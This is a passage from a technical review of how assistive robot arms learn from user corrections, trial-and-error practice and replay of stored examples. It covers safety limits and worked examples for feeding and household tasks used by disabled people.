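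The right value of β depends on the user. A β of 5 suits someone whose nudges point to the right preference 99.3% of the time. If they are right only 70% of the time, β should be ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A value tuned on able-bodied testers will probably be too high for a user with a tremor.

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, turn a push on the arm into a changed preference while the arm is still moving. The system bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, and takes the result as the path that the person intended. It compares the features Φ of the two paths and adjusts θ. Written in terms of costs, the rule is

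θ_new = θ − η(Φ_intended − Φ_planned)

where η sets the size of the step. If the push lowers the cup, the difference in height is negative, so height becomes more costly. A planner then works out a new path that keeps the cup low after the person lets go.

In a laboratory study, ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, pushed a robot arm to correct the way it carried a cup. They used less force and spent less time correcting the arm when it learned this way than when it yielded to each push and then returned to its old path. But they didn't find the learning robot any more predictable. All ten had technical backgrounds, and the paper doesn't describe any of them as disabled.

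The method needs a planner that can use θ. A VLA has no such list of costs, so an engineer would have to connect the inferred preference to something else, such as a setting for approach distance or a rule for choosing among proposed action chunks.

### Estimating reliability from the correction itself

With a fixed β, the robot treats every correction as equally reliable. It also assumes that its model already includes the feature the person cares about. If someone pushes the arm to tilt a cup upright and the model's only feature is height, the robot will interpret the push as a preference about height.

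Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, estimate β separately for each correction. They compare the person's push, *u*, with *u**, the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = *k* / (2λ(‖*u*‖² − ‖*u**‖²))

Here *k* is the number of values that describe a push, and λ is the weight given to effort. Suppose *k*/(2λ) is 8 and the robot can represent only preferences about height. A person pushes down with a force of 3 and sideways with a force of 1. The squared size of this push is 10, and pushing straight down would have needed only 9. The difference is 1, so β is 8/1 = 8. If the sideways force is 4 instead, the squared size is 25, the difference is 16, and β is 8/16 = 0.5. That much extra effort suggests that the person wanted something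 other than a change in height.

The system then converts β into *p*, the probability that a known feature explains the correction. It bases this conversion on earlier trials in which the researchers told people what to correct. The system multiplies the change in θ by *p*, so a well-explained push has its full effect and a poorly explained one has almost none.

Twelve campus volunteers aged 18 to 30 tried this on a real arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. Estimating β made no significant difference when the robot's model included the feature they were correcting, but when the model lacked that feature, it significantly reduced the error in the robot's behaviour (p = 0.001), and the volunteers reported less unwanted learning. The paper doesn't mention any disability, and everyone corrected the arm by pushing it, which many users of an assistive arm can't do.

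The β estimate has a serious weakness for users with limited motor control. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how the person gives corrections. A user with spasms may push inefficiently even when the robot's model includes what they want. A two-axis joystick can also force someone to move left and then down when a single diagonal movement would be best. These valid corrections would get a low β, so the robot would learn least from the users who have the most trouble controlling their input. A fairer version would calculate *u** using only the inputs that the user can make.

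Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot might dismiss a correction it can't explain and carry on with its task. It is reasonable for the robot not to learn from such a correction, but dangerous for it to ignore the correction while moving. If the user steers the fork away from their face, the fork has to move away at once, even if the robot can't explain the correction.

### Changing one feature at a time

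A single push often changes more than the person intended. Someone who pulls a cup down towards the table may also tilt it or bring it closer to their body. Losey and colleagues therefore tested a rule that updates only the feature each correction changes most. If a push changes height by 0.30 and distance from the body by 0.10, with both on the same scale, the robot learns only about height.

One simulated person wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards themselves. This person had to correct the robot in 5.24 time steps on average when it updated all features, and in 3.56 when it updated only one. The two rules worked equally well with a simulated person who made no slips.

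A study with 12 Berkeley volunteers, none described as disabled, gave mixed results. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, the one-feature rule learned the intended preferences better. When only the height was wrong, the rule protected the angle, which was already right, but learned the height significantly less well. In both tasks it produced fewer updates in the wrong direction, but people used no less force or time on corrections, which is disappointing for a user who tires easily.

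The rule also works only if the slip is smaller than the intended change. If the user wants to lower the fork by 0.10 and their shoulder adds a sideways movement of 0.15, the robot learns only the sideways movement.

### What the timing of a correction adds

The timing of a correction is also informative, because the robot's behaviour was presumably still acceptable a few seconds earlier. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) uses this timing to train two small neural networks that estimate *V*, a measure of how good a situation is.

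- Before the correction, the method assumes that things got steadily worse, so *V* should be lower at each moment than at the one before.
- After the correction, it matches 30 points on the corrected path with 30 on the path the robot had planned, and *V* should be higher at each corrected point.

These comparisons assume only that the correction is better than what the robot was about to do. For someone with limited control, that is a much safer assumption than that the correction is perfect.

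Wang tested the method on 876 recorded corrections. Predictions of when a person would step in had an average error of about 0.9 seconds using comparisons from before the correction, and 1.2 seconds using the point-by-point comparisons from after it. Predictions were less accurate under the assumption that behaviour first improved and then got worse. Using both kinds of comparison to work out the person's goal was not significantly better than using only those from after the correction. Wang didn't use what was learned to change a robot's behaviour, so the study doesn't show that people would have to correct the robot less.

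The timing of a correction seems most useful when little else is known about what the user wants. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that timing helped to identify a person's goal from the start of a correction, but added little to the learning of precise requirements. Timing might therefore help a robot guess which bowl the user wants, but do little to help it learn exactly how far from the lips the spoon should stop. It could be valuable for someone who can only use a switch, since the time of a press can be recorded even though the press doesn't indicate a direction.

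A delay in the user's signal can make the robot learn from the wrong point in its movement. If the arm moves at 10 cm a second and the user's press comes half a second late, the robot will link the correction to a point 5 cm beyond the one that bothered them. An installer can measure the average delay and subtract it, but a delay that varies with fatigue is harder to correct for.

Wang's study at Yale used corrections collected for *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). People watched an arm put coloured shapes into matching holes and guided it by hand when they thought it was going wrong. That paper reports 60 participants, while Wang gives 120 for the same source. Neither paper mentions disabled participants, and the 60 had to be able to stand for up to an hour.

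Their timing depended partly on the robot's record. When the arm's movements made its goal clear early, people stepped in after an average of 13.6 seconds if the robot was usually right and 14.8 seconds if it was usually wrong. The researchers suggest that people expect more of a good robot and give a bad one the benefit of the doubt. As a robot improves, an earlier correction may therefore reflect the user's higher standards rather than worse behaviour.

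### Why silence is not approval

Most attempts end without a correction. The Yale experiment shows one problem with storing all of them as successes. The incompetent robot was on course to succeed in 25% of its attempts and the competent one in 75%.

| | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

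These rates imply that about 26% of the incompetent robot's uncorrected attempts were failures, compared with 1% for the competent one. The paper gives 4% and 7%, which reverses the order and is hard to reconcile with its other figures. If the rates in the table are right, the lack of a correction is least informative when the robot is still bad at the task and has the most to learn.

These participants could reach the arm, and they believed that they would earn more if it succeeded. A user with limited movement will probably miss many more failures. Suppose that 20% of attempts fail, that the user can flag 30% of the failures, and that they never flag a success. Of 100 attempts, 20 fail and the user flags six. The other 94 attempts pass in silence, and 14 of them are failures:

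14/94 = 14.9%

Without feedback, the robot would estimate a 20% chance that an attempt had failed. The user's silence lowers that only to about 15%, so it is very weak evidence of success. In general, if a proportion *f* of attempts fail and the user can flag a proportion *r* of those failures, the share of failures among unflagged attempts is *f*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *fr*).

| Failures the user can flag | Failures among unflagged attempts |
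|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 60% | 9.1% |
| 30% | 14.9% |
| 10% | 18.4% |

In the invented case, the robot makes 90 approaches a day. If 20% of them fail and the user flags 30% of the failures, the robot would store about 13 bad approaches a day as good examples, and retraining on them would reinforce their errors.

Keeping unflagged attempts out of the training set is safer unless the user has explicitly approved them. The robot could ask "Was that all right?" after one approach in ten, chosen at random. That would mean nine questions a day, and ten days of answers would be enough to estimate a 20% failure rate to within about eight percentage points, provided that the user answers accurately. If the robot asked only when something seemed wrong, the answers would make its overall performance look worse than it is.

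### When a constant bias looks reliable

The defences work best against slips that vary. Suppose a user's shoulder pulls every correction 3 cm to the right. In the earlier model of a recorded correction, *y* = *u* + *b* + *ε*, that pull is the bias *b*. If the cost is the squared distance from the preferred position, the values that best fit a series of corrections are

preferred position = average of *y*, β = 1/(2*s*²)

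where *s* is the scatter of the corrections around their own average. The bias shifts every correction equally, so it has no effect on *s* or on β.

Suppose one user has a tremor that scatters their corrections by 1 cm around the right place, which gives a β of 0.5. Another user's corrections are centred 3 cm too far to the right but scatter by only 0.3 cm, which gives a β of 5.6. The robot would rely far more on the second user's corrections, although only the first user's are right on average.

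Bobu and colleagues' per-push estimate has the same blind spot, because a steady push to the right is an efficient way to ask for "further right". A similar problem arose when they asked 12 people to demonstrate keeping a cup away from their own bodies. The robot's model did not include that feature, but it did include distance from a laptop, which some of the paths also happened to avoid. From one such demonstration, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Combining the demonstrations from all 12 people lowered its confidence, because some people had not avoided the laptop. Corrections from a user whose shoulder always pulls the same way lack this variety.

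The system therefore needs outside information, such as the results of a test with known targets. With the arm away from the user, an installer marks a spot and asks the user to steer the gripper to it ten times. The average miss measures the bias, and the scatter gives a suitable β. For the second user, ten attempts would measure the 3 cm bias to within about 0.2 cm, and the system could subtract it from later corrections. Farhadi and colleagues describe this sort of tuning to one person's input habits as part of personalising shared autonomy. The test needs repeating when the user's seat or posture changes, because subtracting an outdated bias would introduce a new error.

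A user who can watch the fork will often notice the drift and steer back, so the place where they finally stop, especially if they confirm it with a switch, is better evidence of what they want than the direction of their first push.

The robot can also state the inferred rule before adopting it: "From now on, I'll bring the fork in 3 cm further to the right. Is that what you want?" If the user answers by speech or with a different switch, the pull in their shoulder doesn't affect the answer. The robot should ask this before every lasting change, because biased corrections look reliable and would never trigger a question reserved for doubtful cases. A "no" should cancel the rule. If the system instead counted it as evidence from a switch that is right 90% of the time, odds of 148 to 1 in favour of the wrong rule would fall only to about 16 to 1.

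Corrections should change only preferences, such as which side the fork comes from, and never the permitted contact force, because a spasm can push a joystick to its limit without the user wanting the fork to press harder. Within the engineers' fixed limits, the arm can slow down or back away as soon as the user signals, but it should wait for the user's clear "yes" before making a lasting change that brings it closer or makes it faster.

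## Letting the robot learn by trial and error while people are at home

Demonstrations and corrections only work if someone can show the robot at least part of the right movement. With reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), the robot can find a better movement itself, which could help with a sticking cupboard door that nobody can open smoothly by remote control. But the arm will also make movements that nobody has checked, in the home of someone who can't move out of its way.

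### Attempt, score, update, reset

Recent systems mostly start from a VLA that already succeeds some of the time, and repeat four steps.

1. Attempt. The policy proposes an action chunk, the system may change it slightly, and the arm carries it out.
2. Score. When the attempt ends, the robot receives a reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. Update. A second network, called the critic, learns to predict how much reward will follow a given movement. Training then makes the highly rated movements more likely.
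4. Reset. Somebody puts the objects back for the next attempt.

The robot needs a critic because one score at the end doesn't show which movements helped. Training pushes the critic's estimate *Q* for a movement *a* in situation *s* towards

*r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ and *a*′ are the next situation and movement, and γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, the movement that completes the task is worth 1, the one before it 0.99, and one 100 steps earlier about 0.37. Early movements in a long task therefore get only a weak signal.

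A computer updates the robot's learned behaviour, but the other steps usually involve an able-bodied person, who watches each attempt with a hand on the controls, judges the result and picks up whatever fell. The user in the invented case could judge the result with a yes/no switch but could not do the other tasks.

### What robots now learn by practising

In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) trained a laboratory arm on eight tasks: flipping a toy egg, scooping sweets, picking up a cube, putting a flower in a bottle, potting a pool ball, and three steps in hanging up a string of lights and plugging it in. Before practice, the policy had been fine-tuned on demonstrations and averaged 20.5 successes in 30 trials. After an average of 19.1 minutes of practice per task, it succeeded in all 30 trials on every task, although with only 30 trials per task, the true failure rate could still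 be nearly one in ten.

For each decision, the VLA proposes eight action chunks, and a small network makes a slightly changed version of each. The arm carries out whichever of these 16 chunks the critic rates highest. The practice times closely match the time the control steps alone would take, so they evidently leave out the demonstrations, the resets and the pauses for training.

A person also took over with a 3D mouse when the arm went wrong, mostly early in practice. In follow-up tests, the robot reached 30 out of 30 without this help, but needed substantially more practice. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, ran EXPO-FT without corrections on longer tasks with a fixed amount of practice, and the resulting policy performed worse than the one it had started from. The training also sometimes spoiled a cable-unplugging movement that had worked before, a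 form of forgetting. EXPO-FT's perfect scores are therefore a poor guide to what an unsupervised arm would achieve in a kitchen.

Su and colleagues' method, PARTS, has the robot practise only the steps that often fail. If four steps of a five-step task each work 98% of the time and the other works half the time, the whole task succeeds 46% of the time, and practising the four reliable steps would gain very little. PARTS leaves the VLA frozen and trains a small network for each weak step. This network can make only limited changes to selected parts of the movement, such as how far the gripper closes, and it switches off when the step ends.

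With 29 minutes of practice, PARTS raised a single arm's success rate from 50% to 95% at moving a cable from one router to another. On a two-armed robot, the reported average rose from 32% to 61%, but it combines different measures for two tasks. The share of LEGO bricks sorted in time rose from 54% to 82%. Together with the averages, this implies that the rate of complete success at putting earbuds in their case rose from 10% to 40%.

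Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, tried to avoid resets by pairing tasks that reverse each other, such as opening and closing a drawer, so that one attempt can start where another ended. A vision-language model identifies which tasks are possible in the current scene. Their system, FIND, then favours tasks with lower recent success rates, giving one with 40% success six times the weight of one with 90%. Average success on eight laboratory tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%.

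RECAP, a method from Physical Intelligence, is the closest of the four to household use. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) used it in *π∗0.6* to teach two-armed robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. A network predicts how much longer the task will take. The method labels movements "positive" if they turn out sufficiently better than predicted and "negative" otherwise. The policy trains on both kinds of movement with their labels, and in use it always receives the "positive" label. On varied laundry and espresso, this more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours.

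RECAP retrains on a batch of attempts before installing the new version, so somebody could test each version first. But training a robot to fold T-shirts with the collar centred and facing up took 1,200 attempts, after which it succeeded 97% of the time. A cupboard door opened six times a day would take 200 days to provide that many, so ordinary use is too slow and the robot needs separate practice sessions. RECAP's reward also subtracts a point for every step before success, which is sensible for laundry but would teach a feeding arm to rush towards the mouth.

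| Method | Help before practice | Help during attempts | Who scores | Who resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXPO-FT | 10 to 40 demonstrations per task | A person takes over when needed | Rules written for each task | A person after every attempt in three tasks, sometimes in others |
| RECAP | Demonstrations of each task | An expert takes over in some attempts | A person | A person |
| FIND | 50 demonstrations per task | None | A vision-language model | A person, when the robot gets stuck |
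| PARTS | Demonstrations; people find the weak steps and set limits | None | Software, with a person checking the earbuds | The robot where it can, otherwise a person |

None of the four studies mentions a disabled user, and none of the tasks involved touching anyone.

Scoring is the easiest job to automate. The model that Fang and colleagues chose judged all 100 test pairs of before-and-after images correctly. Resetting the scene is harder, and in one six-hour run of 456 attempts, a person had to step in 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average. In 21 cases the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, in seven the objects had become hard to separate, and in two an object was out of reach. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes, so an arm left to practise overnight would probably spend most of the night waiting for someone to reset the scene.

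### Why an average limit allows rare injuries

One way to discourage dangerous movements is to give the robot costs as well as rewards. Constrained learning looks for the policy that will

maximise E[Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ*c*ₜ] ≤ *d*

where *r*ₜ and *c*ₜ are the reward and cost at step *t*, E means the average over many attempts, and *d* is the permitted cost. *SafeVLA* trains a VLA this way, with a separate budget for each kind of harm, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). In practice, training usually maximises the reward minus λ times the cost. It raises λ while the average cost is over budget and lowers it again afterwards.

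A limit on average harm can still allow rare, severe injuries. Suppose an engineer scores a light touch on the cheek as 1 unit of harm and a fork in the eye as 100, and sets the limit at an average of 0.1 per approach. A robot that put a fork in the user's eye once in every 1,000 approaches, and caused no other harm, would meet that limit.

| Policy | What goes wrong | Average cost | Within budget? |
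|---|---|---|---|
| A | A light touch in one approach in 10 | 0.1 | Yes |
| B | A fork in the eye in one approach in 1,000 | 0.1 | Yes |

The formula treats the two policies as equally safe. In the invented case, policy B would injure the user's eye about every 11 days.

The engineer could raise the penalty for an eye injury to 10,000, which would lower the permitted rate to one injury in 100,000 approaches. But the robot would need three years of meals to make that many approaches. It could hardly learn from experience whether it was within the permitted rate, and nobody would want it to risk eye injuries to find out.

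The budget also applies only to the final policy, so the robot may exceed it during training. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such violations do no harm in simulation but can hurt people in the real world. *SafeDojo* (2026) therefore applies the constraint inside a world model, a network that predicts the results of each movement. Practice then endangers no one, but the resulting policy may still be unsafe in the real world if the predictions are wrong.

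### Braking while there is still time

Reachability methods work out whether the robot can still avoid harm from where it is now. Take a spoon moving in a straight line towards a face that keeps still. It is a distance *x* away and moves at speed *v*. The arm needs a time τ to react and then slows down at a rate *b*. The distance left after an emergency stop is

*V* = *x* − *v*τ − *v*²/(2*b*)

If *V* is zero or more, the arm can still stop in time. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 1 metre per second squared:

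| Distance to the face | Speed | Distance needed to stop | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 10 cm/s | 1.5 cm | +1.5 cm |
| 3 cm | 20 cm/s | 4 cm | −1 cm |

In the second row, the spoon hasn't touched anything yet, but no command can now prevent contact. A rule that acts only when the spoon is 2 cm away would act too late. When the spoon is 3 cm away, the highest safe speed is about 16 cm a second.

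The general definition is

*V*(*s*) = max over policies of min over time of ℓ(*s*ₜ)

where ℓ is the safety margin, here the distance to the face. The robot takes the best policy available from state *s* and finds the smallest margin that would ever occur. It may explore while *V* is comfortably above zero, and has to brake or retreat before *V* becomes negative. Unlike an average budget, this doesn't let many harmless approaches make up for one bad one.

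The safe distance depends on how the engineers assume the user will move. If the user's head jerks forward at 30 cm a second, it moves 6 cm in the 0.2 seconds that the slower spoon needs to stop, so the safe distance rises from 1.5 cm to 7.5 cm. The head may also keep moving after the spoon has stopped. The spoon has to reach the user's mouth to feed them, so for bite transfer the engineers would have to allow gentle contact at the mouth and forbid contact that is too fast or too hard.

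### How much harm the learned versions still allow

*V* has no simple formula for an arm with seven joints and several cameras, so researchers train a safety critic to estimate it. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses one during fine-tuning. Training uses only the task reward in situations that the critic rates as safe, and otherwise only pushes the policy towards safer movements. The safety margins come from a vision-language model that rates camera images on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is.

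Tayal and Nambi report that, across five simulated tasks, ShieldVLA reduced cumulative safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. The paper's results for each task give a somewhat smaller reduction in cost, 47% if the tasks are weighted equally and 55% if their costs are added together.

Only one of the tasks used a fixed robot arm, which had to reach a target without hitting a cylinder. The safety penalty per attempt fell from 13.4 to 3.5, but the arm reached the target without a violation in only 45% of attempts. When the critic learned from a plain collision signal instead of the image ratings, the penalty was 1.2 and the success rate fell to 25%. The more cautious version, trained on the collision signal, would be the better starting point for tasks near a face, despite its lower success rate.

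The method has no formal guarantee, and the critic can learn where danger begins only if the policy gets close to danger during training. For a feeding arm, that training has to happen in simulation or with a dummy head.

ShieldVLA's policy runs without a separate check after training. A safety filter instead checks each proposed action during use and alters or blocks the unsafe ones. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) presents a filter that takes its constraint in words, such as "avoid the milk box". If the critic rates the next movement as unsafe, the filter looks for a similar one rated as safe.

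This would be very useful in a home if it worked well, because a user could say "stay away from my breathing tube" without waiting for an engineer. So far it works only partly. The team tested the filter on 50 simulated scenes per task, using camera images:

| | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a block: attempts with a forbidden collision | 76% | 46% |
| Moving a block: successful attempts | 100% | 40% |
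| Wiping a table: attempts with a forbidden collision | 84% | 72% |
| Wiping a table: share of dirt removed | 62% | 6% |

In a separate test with the block-moving filter, the arm hit the named obstacle in 26% of attempts with familiar objects and 52% with unfamiliar ones. Tabbara and colleagues also tested 11 vision-language models on detecting violations in images. The most accurate model overall detected only 56.4% of them, so such a model shouldn't be the only check on whether a movement near a person was safe.

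One possible improvement is to account for the critic's uncertainty. *SEVI* (2026) switches a real robot to a recovery policy when either the predicted risk or the uncertainty is too high. The critic and the recovery policy learn from demonstrations of failures and recoveries, and nobody should record those with a person in the chair either.

The simulated scenes are full of hazards, so their collision rates don't predict how often an arm would hit a user. They do show how much harm can remain after a large improvement. If an exploring arm made one bad approach in 100, a 57% cut would still leave the user in the invented case with nearly three bad approaches a week. Learned safety critics can make practice less destructive, but not safe enough to justify practising on a user's face.

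### Keeping people out of reach

The most dependable protection is to let the arm practise only when nobody is close enough for it to hit. This doesn't require the robot to recognise danger correctly. *ENPIRE* (2026) confines a practising robot to a fixed region and a safe range of motion. Any breach ends the attempt and triggers an automatic reset. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also relies on simple geometric rules. At home, such limits should run in separate software that the learning process can't change.

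Trial-and-error learning is awkward for an arm mounted on a wheelchair, because the user is always within the arm's reach while sitting in the chair. The arm can practise while the user is in bed and the chair is in another room, with its brakes on and its drive motors off. The user can't use the chair or the arm during practice, so sessions should be short and the user should choose when they happen.

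Other people may walk in. If somebody approaches at 1.6 metres a second and the system takes half a second to detect them and stop the arm, the detection boundary has to be at least 80 cm beyond the arm's reach. A child or a pet may not trigger a sensor at adult height, so it is sensible to close the door as well.

Keeping people at a distance protects them only during practice, but the update may change what the arm does later, when the user is back in the chair. This is a good reason to prefer small networks that are active only during the practised step, as in PARTS, over retraining the whole VLA.

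Some exploration can continue at meals, such as trying different plate positions within fixed constraints, as in Silver and colleagues' work.

### What to practise, and where

The following division is a cautious starting point for an arm that feeds its user.

| Skill | Where the arm may practise | Objects and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a cupboard or drawer | At home, with everybody out of reach | Empty the cupboard; set the force just above what the door needs |
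| Picking up and putting down a cup | At home, with everybody out of reach | Empty plastic cup; low lifting height; soft mat |
| Loading a spoon from a bowl | At home, with everybody out of reach | Blunt plastic spoon; cool, soft food; no movement beyond the table |
| Pouring | At home with dry lentils, in a laboratory with liquids | Plastic jug; nothing electrical nearby |
| Handling knives, glass, hot drinks or medicines | Only in simulation or a laboratory | Harmless substitutes first |
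| Feeding, giving drinks, wiping the face, scratching | Only in simulation, then in a laboratory with a dummy head that measures force | No practice on the user |

For a skill that the arm may practise at home, a session could go like this.

1. The installer picks one weak step and checks that better settings, stored examples and a few demonstrations haven't fixed it. The policy should already succeed fairly often. Dong and colleagues began practice at a success rate of about 40% or more.
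2. The installer pairs the step with its opposite where possible, such as opening and closing the door, so that the robot can do most of its own resets.
3. A technician sets the limits on region, speed and force in the arm's controller. If ten good pulls on the door peak at 15 newtons, roughly the weight of 1.5 kg, a limit of 20 newtons leaves some room to explore. The technician then commands a movement past each limit to check that the arm stops. A force that is fine for a door could still injure a face, so these limits are no licence to practise near one.
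4. The user agrees to a time and goes to another room. A caregiver stays within earshot, clears the area and keeps a stop button at hand.
5. The arm practises for about 30 minutes. It stops if a person crosses the boundary, a sensor fails or an object falls where the arm can't safely retrieve it. The caregiver turns off the arm's power before reaching in to reset anything.
6. Software scores each attempt, and the caregiver or the user checks ten recordings chosen at random. If any of those scores is wrong, the technician fixes the scoring before the policy learns from the session.
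7. The technician saves the updated policy as a candidate and puts the previous, tested version back on the arm before the user's next meal.

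## Keeping old skills when new ones are added

Teaching the arm to open a sticking cupboard can leave it unable to pick up a cup. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because the skills share weights, and training on the new skill changes those weights with no test of whether the old one still works.

A toy policy with two weights shows how. It sets the gripper's height in centimetres as

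height = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ come from the camera. For the cup, both inputs are 1 and the right height is 10. For the cupboard door, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right height is 9. The policy starts with weights of 6 and 4, so it gets the cup right and reaches 3 cm too low for the door. Training on the door alone raises *w*₁ to 9 and leaves *w*₂ at 4, because *w*₂ has no effect on the door. The gripper now goes to 13 cm for the cup. Weights of 9 and 1 would suit both skills, but training had no cup examples to lead it there.

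A VLA has billions of weights, which leaves more room for changes that suit both the old skill and the new one. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly training on a new task disturbs the weights that earlier tasks depend on. They got 0.02 for a VLA with 7 billion weights and 0.16 for a network with 12 million.

Large policies still forget old skills, and the resulting mistakes don't always look clumsy. In *Beyond Expert Replay*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation on two tasks, first putting a bowl on a stove and later putting it on a cabinet. Before training on the second task, the policy succeeded at the first in 43 and 39 of 50 trials, in two training runs. Afterwards, when instructed to put the bowl on the stove, it put the bowl on the cabinet in 47 and 49 of 50 trials, even though training on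 the second task had included 100 stored images from the first. In a home, such an arm might smoothly put a cup away when the user had asked for it on the table.

A robot may relearn a lost skill quickly. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, found that π0 regained lost skills in about 6–11% of the training steps it first needed to learn them. The retraining used all the original demonstrations, so this helps only if somebody has kept them.

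### Measuring the loss

Suppose an arm learns three skills in turn, and a technician tests every skill learned so far after each round of training.

| After learning | Cup | Drawer | Towel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 90% | | |
| Drawer | 70% | 80% | |
| Towel | 60% | 75% | 85% |

Backward transfer is the average change in the earlier skills since the robot first learned them. If *c*(*j*, *k*) is the success rate on skill *j* after training on skill *k*, and there are *K* skills,

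backward transfer = (1/(*K* − 1)) Σ [*c*(*j*, *K*) − *c*(*j*, *j*)]

where the sum runs over every skill except the last. Here the cup has lost 30 percentage points and the drawer 5, so backward transfer is (−30 − 5)/2 = −17.5.

Many papers instead report negative backward transfer, in which a positive number means loss. Hu and colleagues' formula gives +17.5 for this table, rather than −17.5. Liu, Kim and colleagues also average each skill's loss over all the later tests, then divide the sum by the total number of skills. The cup's average loss is then (20 + 30)/2 = 25 and the drawer's is 5, so the score is (25 + 5)/3 = +10.

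An average can also hide a collapse in one skill if others improve. A skill that worked only 40% of the time can lose at most 40 percentage points, so a robot that performs poorly may appear to forget less than one that performs well. The full table of results for each skill is more useful to the user than any of these scores.

### Two studies that agree more than they seem to

Experience replay mixes stored examples of old tasks into training on a new one. Two studies from 2026 tested it on vision-language-action models (VLAs), one of them in simulation. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested it on real arms. Neither study involved disabled users or a home.

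| | Liu, Kim and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Simulation (LIBERO-Object) | Real arms in a laboratory |
| Policy | π0 | π0.5 |
| Tasks, in sequence | Ten, all putting groceries in a basket | Five: stacking bowls, hanging up a cup, pressing a button, folding a towel, pushing a box |
| Without replay | Forgetting of +0.696 | Final average of 31.4 out of 100; backward transfer of −81.0 |
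| With replay | Forgetting of −0.007 | Final average of 97.2; backward transfer of +1.5 |

Zhu and colleagues give partial credit, so their scores aren't success rates. After training without replay, the arm averaged only 20 points on stacking bowls, although bringing the gripper within 3 cm of the bowl earns 25. It scored 0 on hanging up the cup, so it never grasped the cup. Results were similar on five two-armed tasks, where the final average was 38.3 without replay and 97.2 with it.

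Zhu and colleagues conclude that VLAs forget more on real robots than simulated tests had suggested. Their results without replay support this only weakly. Scores on the old tasks fell by 81 points in the single-arm sequence and 69 in the two-armed one, compared with about 70 for π0 and 75 for GR00T in simulation, although the two studies calculate forgetting differently. In both studies, replay affected forgetting far more than the move from simulation to real arms did.

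Zhu and colleagues also make three criticisms of simulated tests:

- The tasks are too alike. The arm, the surroundings and the type of movement hardly change, so a new task disturbs the old ones less than it would in real use.
- The policy may have seen the test tasks in pretraining. A high score could then come from old memories instead of successful protection.
- Some studies calculate the scale for the robot's movements from all the tasks before training on the first. A robot in a home can't know what its user will ask for next year.

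Overlap with pretraining can't be the whole explanation. Liu, Kim and colleagues also trained a version of π0 that had learned from images and text but not robot recordings. With 1,000 stored frames per task, it forgot almost nothing (+0.016) and succeeded about 90% of the time. A version that started from random weights didn't forget either, though it learned the tasks less well. Pretraining made more difference when the memory was small, so overlap could have inflated the small-memory results.

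The first criticism has stronger support. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, repeated the simulated experiment and again found almost no forgetting in unchanged scenes. When they changed the lighting, camera positions, layouts, wording or other conditions of the old tasks, average forgetting rose to between +0.16 and +0.48, depending on the group of tasks, and success often fell to nearly zero after training on one or two further tasks. The stored examples all showed the original conditions, so replay did little to preserve performance under other conditions. Zhu and colleagues kept the same laboratory setup throughout, so their method may have the same weakness despite its score of 97.2.

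### How replay works

Zhu and colleagues' method has five steps.

1. Fix the scale for the robot's movements before the first update.
2. After training on a task, store some of its recordings, chosen at random.
3. During training on the next task, take each batch of examples from the memory with probability *f*, and otherwise from the new demonstrations.
4. Multiply the number of training steps by 1/(1 − *f*), so that the new task doesn't get less training. If *f* is 0.2, 4,000 steps become 5,000, and about 1,000 of them use old examples.
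5. Add recordings of the new task to the memory, and delete some of the older ones so that all tasks have equal shares.

The table gives the effect of each choice as backward transfer in points, so a negative number means performance on earlier tasks got worse. The recording counts follow from Zhu and colleagues' storage rule and apply while the arm is learning its fifth task. The frame counts are for π0 in simulation, averaged over three groups of tasks.

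| Choice | Setting | Change in old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings per old task | None | −81.0 |
| | 1 | −9.0 |
| | 2 | +0.3 |
| | 25 | +1.5 |
| Frames per old task | 10 | −58 |
| | 100 | −12 |
| | 1,000 | 0 |
| Share of batches from memory | 5% | −21.1 |
| | 10% | −8.8 |
| | 20% | +1.5 |
| | 50% | +8.7 |

One recording per task prevented most of the loss of old skills. A 20-second recording at 30 frames a second contains 600 frames, far more than ten. This is encouraging for home use because a technician can record one or two good examples of each skill in an afternoon.

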